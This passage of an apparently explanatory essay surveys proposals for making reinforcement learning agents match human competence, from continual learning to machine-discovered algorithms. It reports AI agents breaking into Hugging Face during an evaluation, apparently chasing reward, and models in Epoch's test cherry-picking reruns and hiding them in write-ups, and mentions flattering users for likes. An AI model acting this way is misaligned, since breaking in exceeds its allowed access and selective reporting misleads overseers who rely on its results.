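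Meinke, who worked on both the o3 experiments and Apollo Research's framework, thinks that today's models are fairly consistently reward-seeking. Meinke cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Training had surely never rewarded them for that break-in, so Meinke attributes it to a general pursuit of high reward. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the incident in August 2026 and likewise concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. Such motives are hard to establish afterwards because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model's written reasoning often doesn't match what it goes on to do.

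## What would it take to close the gap?

When an agent earns far less reward than a competent person would, a better reward function may make the task easier, but it doesn't improve the algorithm. Researchers have several ideas for improving the algorithm or giving it more to learn from, but they disagree about whether the field needs new methods or more of what it already has.

### Learning that never stops

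Companies usually train a language model, freeze its weights and release it. According to Dohare and colleagues, when a lot of new data arrives, companies tend to discard the network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed think an agent should keep learning for as long as it acts. They base this on the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent can't store the best response to every situation, so it has to keep relearning what it needs as its circumstances change.

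Suppose an agent can store only one number, its prediction of the next observation. The observation alternates between 0 for 1,000 steps and 10 for 1,000 steps. The best fixed prediction is 5, with an average squared error of 25. An agent that moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each new observation is badly wrong just after every change, but its average squared error is only about 0.5. An agent that could store both numbers and the timing of the changes would make no errors and could stop learning. The argument therefore works only if the agent is small compared with its world.

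Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, made this true of every agent by treating the agent as part of its environment. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can run any computer program, including an agent, but the agent occupies only a finite patch and can never hold a copy of the rest of the grid.

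They then defined an objective called interactivity, which in their experiments measures how much better an agent predicts its own experience than a copy that has stopped learning. This objective rewards continued learning by design, so any agent that stops learning does badly on it. That doesn't show that an agent has to keep learning to maximise some other reward, such as a bank balance. Ordinary deep networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks, which can compute only weighted sums of their inputs, did better the larger they were.

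Dohare and colleagues gave image classifiers a long series of tasks, each to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. A standard network classified up to 88 per cent of test images correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a linear network or worse, although the tasks had not become harder. Continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few little-used units, prevented the decline. L2 regularisation also worked, and networks that used it were still improving after 5,000 tasks.

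Losing the ability to learn is different from catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The experiments with image classifiers don't establish that. Dohare and colleagues taught a network 100 kinds of image, five at a time, but kept training it on the old kinds so that forgetting would not affect the result.

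BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reported that Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found a company called Oak Lab. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes its goal as an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. The company shares its name with Sutton's design for such an agent, described in NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a 2025 conference talk. Every part of an Oak agent learns continually. The agent adjusts a separate learning rate for each weight, so in principle it could protect the weights that hold useful old knowledge while others change quickly.

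Oak also builds long plans out of shorter behaviours. A household robot might do it like this:

1. It picks out a feature of its experience, such as whether a door is open.
2. It sets itself the subtask of making the door open.
3. It learns a behaviour that achieves this.
4. It learns to predict where the behaviour leads and what reward it collects on the way.
5. It plans with the whole behaviour as a single step.

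This would remove the main weakness of hierarchical methods, which is that a person often has to choose the subgoals. But a camera image has countless features, and before the robot has found any reward, it has little basis for choosing which ones deserve a subtask. Oak is still a research plan, and its abstract gives no results.

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) suggests that a fair test would use an environment in which increasing an agent's size keeps improving its performance without diminishing returns, and in which the best agent of any fixed size never stops learning. Oak would be convincing if it ran in such an environment for a very long time, kept its early skills, and beat an equally large agent that researchers retrained from scratch at intervals with the same total computation. This result would be much less interesting if a model with frozen weights did as well by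 writing notes, the method GPT-6 Astra used in NetHack.

### Learning from the world instead of from text

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI companies have used, or soon will use, most of the human text that can improve a strong model, and that this text can't contain discoveries nobody has made. An agent trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago by Newton's laws. To improve on that reasoning, either agent would have had to make predictions and test them.

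In their programme, an agent has one stream of experience that lasts for years. It acts through computers, sensors and machines as well as conversation, and it plans with a world model that it keeps correcting. Its rewards come from the measured effects of its actions rather than a person's prior judgement of them. For example, if a user asks to get fitter, a neural network could turn the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would then adjust that network, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a great deal of learning.

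These measurements would arrive daily or hourly, which would make the reward much less sparse. But they are substitutes for what the user wants, and they can improve when it doesn't. For example, a step counter goes up when someone shakes it. The user's feedback is supposed to catch such errors, but it can do so only if the user notices them.

Silver and Sutton's main example of success is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, and reinforcement learning then generated 100 million more. But a proof checker, much like a board game, gives quick feedback under fixed rules. Silver and Sutton write that earlier agents "did not leap the gap" from closed simulations to open-ended reality.

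Time is the biggest obstacle to doing the same outside mathematics. If a health agent had to wait three months to find out whether its advice worked, it would take 25 years to collect 100 million results from a million users. The agent might need far fewer results, because a world model can also learn from everything observed during those months, but nobody has shown how many fewer.

Sutton seems to have become more critical of existing methods. In 2025, Silver and Sutton wrote that today's technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", was already a sufficiently powerful foundation. A year later, The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quoted Sutton calling current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". Both statements can be true if nobody has invented the appropriate algorithms yet, which is close to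 what Byrnes says.

A more modest version of the programme is to train existing models on what happens when people use them. *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup* (2026) describes Trajectory, a company that wants to help other businesses improve their AI products in this way. The article also reports that technology companies have generally struggled to build products that learn from their mistakes in real time.

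A user normally sees one answer, so the company never learns how the alternatives would have turned out. GRPO, by contrast, relies on comparing several attempts at the same problem. Patel's point about repeatable tasks applies here too. Exploration is also awkward when a real customer has to put up with the failed experiments. And the rewards can be poor. Silver and Sutton list "likes" among their signals from the world, but a model can get likes by flattering people.

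A company could test whether the weights need to change. It could run two copies of a model for several months and let both keep notes, but train only one on its experience with users. If that copy then did clearly better with new users on problems that neither could solve before, the training would have added something that notes could not. Silver and Sutton would also count improvement through notes as learning, since their definition of reinforcement learning allows an agent to adapt "by any means".

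### More environments, and more varied ones

Another proposal is to keep the existing algorithms and train on many more environments. An agent that has to succeed in thousands of environments can't rely on a memorised route, and skills from easy tasks may help it find the reward in hard ones. The ProcGen results are good evidence for this within families of similar games, and practice on GlyphBench's text games also made a language model somewhat better at other puzzles.

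The order in which an agent practises tasks matters, as well as the amount of practice. Sullivan (2025), in *Applying Policy Gradient Methods to Open-Ended Domains*, notes that the well-known agents for StarCraft II, Dota 2, *Minecraft* and Gran Turismo all used a curriculum, with designers controlling which tasks the agents practised and when. But systematic studies of curricula are rare outside toy environments.

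Many automatic curricula select tasks that the agent sometimes solves. If the agent solves a task with probability p, a simple score for how much it can learn from it is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a task it solves half the time and about 0.01 for one it solves 1 per cent of the time. A task it never solves scores zero, so the curriculum needs a chain of intermediate tasks that leads to that task.

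In two-player games, difficulty depends on the opponent as well as the level. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MAESTRO, which stores earlier opponents and, for each one, the levels where the agent seems to fall furthest short of what it could achieve. It then trains the agent on the pairs of opponent and level where this shortfall seems largest. As training went on, it chose laser tag arenas with more walls and racing tracks with more sharp bends.

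The same thesis also shows how hard it is to train an agent for every situation. The program MADRID searched for starting positions in simulated football where TiZero, a leading agent, did much worse than other policies would have. It found weaknesses all over the pitch, including mistakes about the offside rule. An agent can therefore be very good on average and still have weaknesses that its training never exposed.

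Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" because no simulator is as complex as the world. Simulated practice can still be useful, since robots trained entirely in simulation have gone on to work with physical objects. Their objection is more serious for tasks like running a company, where the difficult part is other people's behaviour. Someone also has to supply a reward for each new environment, and Apollo Research's framework predicts that varied training will favour agents that seek reward for its own sake.

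To test whether scale alone can close the gap, researchers could train agents on 10, 100 and then 1,000 different kinds of environment, rather than on more levels of a familiar game. They could then test each agent on kinds it has never seen, including some outside simulation. If success kept rising steadily, scale might be enough. An early plateau would suggest that the algorithm itself was the limit.

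### Algorithms found by machine

If the algorithm is the limit, a machine might find a better one. The best evidence for this so far is DiscoRL, in which a neural network learned the update rule from the experience of many agents. The rule trained on 57 Atari games reached a human-normalised interquartile mean of 13.86 on them, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). This beat every earlier hand-designed rule. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) suggests that automated methods may come to lead the design of such algorithms, because they improve with more data and computation.

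However, the search for a rule relies on rewards too. An environment where every agent earns nothing provides no signal for how to change the rule. DiscoRL could still find better ways to explore in easier games and carry them over to harder ones, which would be its most valuable use. Mining a diamond with a discovered rule in Craftium with no intermediate rewards, where plain PPO made almost no progress, would be a strong result. It is also hard to know whether DiscoRL's search method is the right one. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a severe lack of comparisons between ways of learning an algorithm.

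Language models can search for algorithms by writing code. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how DeepMind's AlphaEvolve proposes changes to a program, tests them and builds on the best versions. For games with hidden information, such as poker, AlphaEvolve found learning algorithms that beat strong existing ones. One of them adjusts how quickly it discounts old experience based on how much the results have been fluctuating.

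It is harder to invent a method without an existing program to improve. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new way of training a language model after pretraining. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

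On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, it achieved 15 per cent, seemingly by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better by repeating almost identical runs and reporting the best. If a useless method's score varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than average. The models' written reasoning showed that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up altogether.

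Newer models' training data probably included descriptions of SDPO, but the models did not match it. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method without naming it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Coming up with the idea was therefore not the only difficulty.

Epoch's comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because it sets them against a finished paper on a method that worked, and people publish few of the ideas that fail. A human team with 3,000 GPU-hours and no knowledge of SDPO might not have matched it either. One method is also a small sample. But Prime Intellect found something similar in a different test of AI research, also without internet access. Models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

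These results may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye call progress exceptionally fast, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reached the same conclusion from METR's tests of public models. It added that the abilities are becoming harder to measure. Repeating Epoch's test with several unpublished methods, and with human teams on the same budget, would give a much clearer answer.

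### The brain as proof that it can be done

Byrnes's main evidence that a better algorithm exists is the human brain. It runs on only 20 watts, so it uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in 30 years. If each processor drew about a kilowatt, the 100,000 GPU-hours that Khatri and colleagues spent training one model to solve mathematics problems would have used about 19 times as much energy.

A commenter objected that this leaves out evolution, which they estimated took at least 10⁴² calculations to make people good at learning. Byrnes replied that the right comparison is with learning during one lifetime, and the commenter accepted this. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, a common rough guess, it performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years, a billion billion times fewer than the estimate for evolution.

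The smaller number is a guess at how much computation it takes to run the brain's algorithm, and the larger one is a guess at how much it took for evolution to find it. Engineers can search much more efficiently than evolution did, but an algorithm that needs little computation to run can still take a great deal to discover.

Evolution can't have given people detailed knowledge the way pretraining gives it to a language model. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, far too little to specify the strength of each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. The genome could hold a good learning rule, a general layout and a set of innate rewards, which is what Byrnes's argument requires.

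But the brain is weaker evidence that an algorithm could maximise *arbitrary* rewards. Evolution selected its rewards, such as food, relief from pain and the approval of others. They come often, and many encourage useful learning. Someone who spends ten years building a company gets smaller rewards along the way and learns from books, colleagues and rivals. Very few people build a billion-dollar business, and the moon landing took hundreds of thousands of people. Nobody knows whether a brain could learn from a single reward after years without any.

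Pretrained models might also make Byrnes's algorithm unnecessary in practice. If a model already knows most of what people have written, it may need to learn only a little from reward. The best models' rapid progress on the card game *Slay the Spire* supports this. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a harder test, in which six models tried 11 realistic tasks from Epoch's ordinary work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Epoch concluded that the models could not yet do its staff's jobs.

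Pretrained models may do well at card games because people have written so much about them, and the models would have little such writing to draw on in a market that doesn't exist yet. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that models can work out unfamiliar rules, at least in small games. A harder test would be as unfamiliar as those games and as long as NetHack, with no reward until the end and no description of the goal. If pretrained models did well on it, Byrnes's algorithm would matter much less for building capable AI, although the models would still not meet Byrnes's own standard of starting from random weights.

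### Telling real advances from tuned ones

Any of these proposals could seem to succeed because its inventors tuned it carefully for the tests they reported. To guard against this, Vinitsky proposes testing algorithms on a very large number of benchmarks. If a new algorithm is no better than an old one and each has an even chance of winning any comparison, the new one has a 19 per cent chance of winning at least four out of five, but less than a one-in-a-billion chance of winning at least 80 out of 100. This assumes that the benchmarks are independent, though, and 100 similar video games provide much less evidence than 100 unrelated tasks.

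Sullivan's thesis shows how broad testing can reveal the limits of a technique. Dreamer uses several techniques to cope with rewards of very different sizes, and it was reasonable to expect them to help other algorithms. Sullivan added five of them to PPO and tested them together, individually, and with each one removed in turn, on 57 Atari games and 35 simulated control tasks. They did not improve PPO in general, though they helped on Atari when rewards kept their original size. They did not help there when every reward was limited to between −1 and 1, as is usual, so testing only with the original rewards could have made them look like a clear advance.

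Large-scale testing takes a lot of compute, which favours algorithms that need little of it to run. Tuning is especially hard for the largest models because, as Hafner and colleagues note, trying many settings can take too much compute. A fair comparison would therefore give each algorithm the same tuning budget and fix its settings before the final tests. Researchers could then rank the algorithms on half of the benchmarks and check whether the ranking held on the other half, and then on a physical robot or a language model. If it did not hold, more benchmarks of the same kind would not help, and researchers would have to test each algorithm on the problem they wanted to solve.
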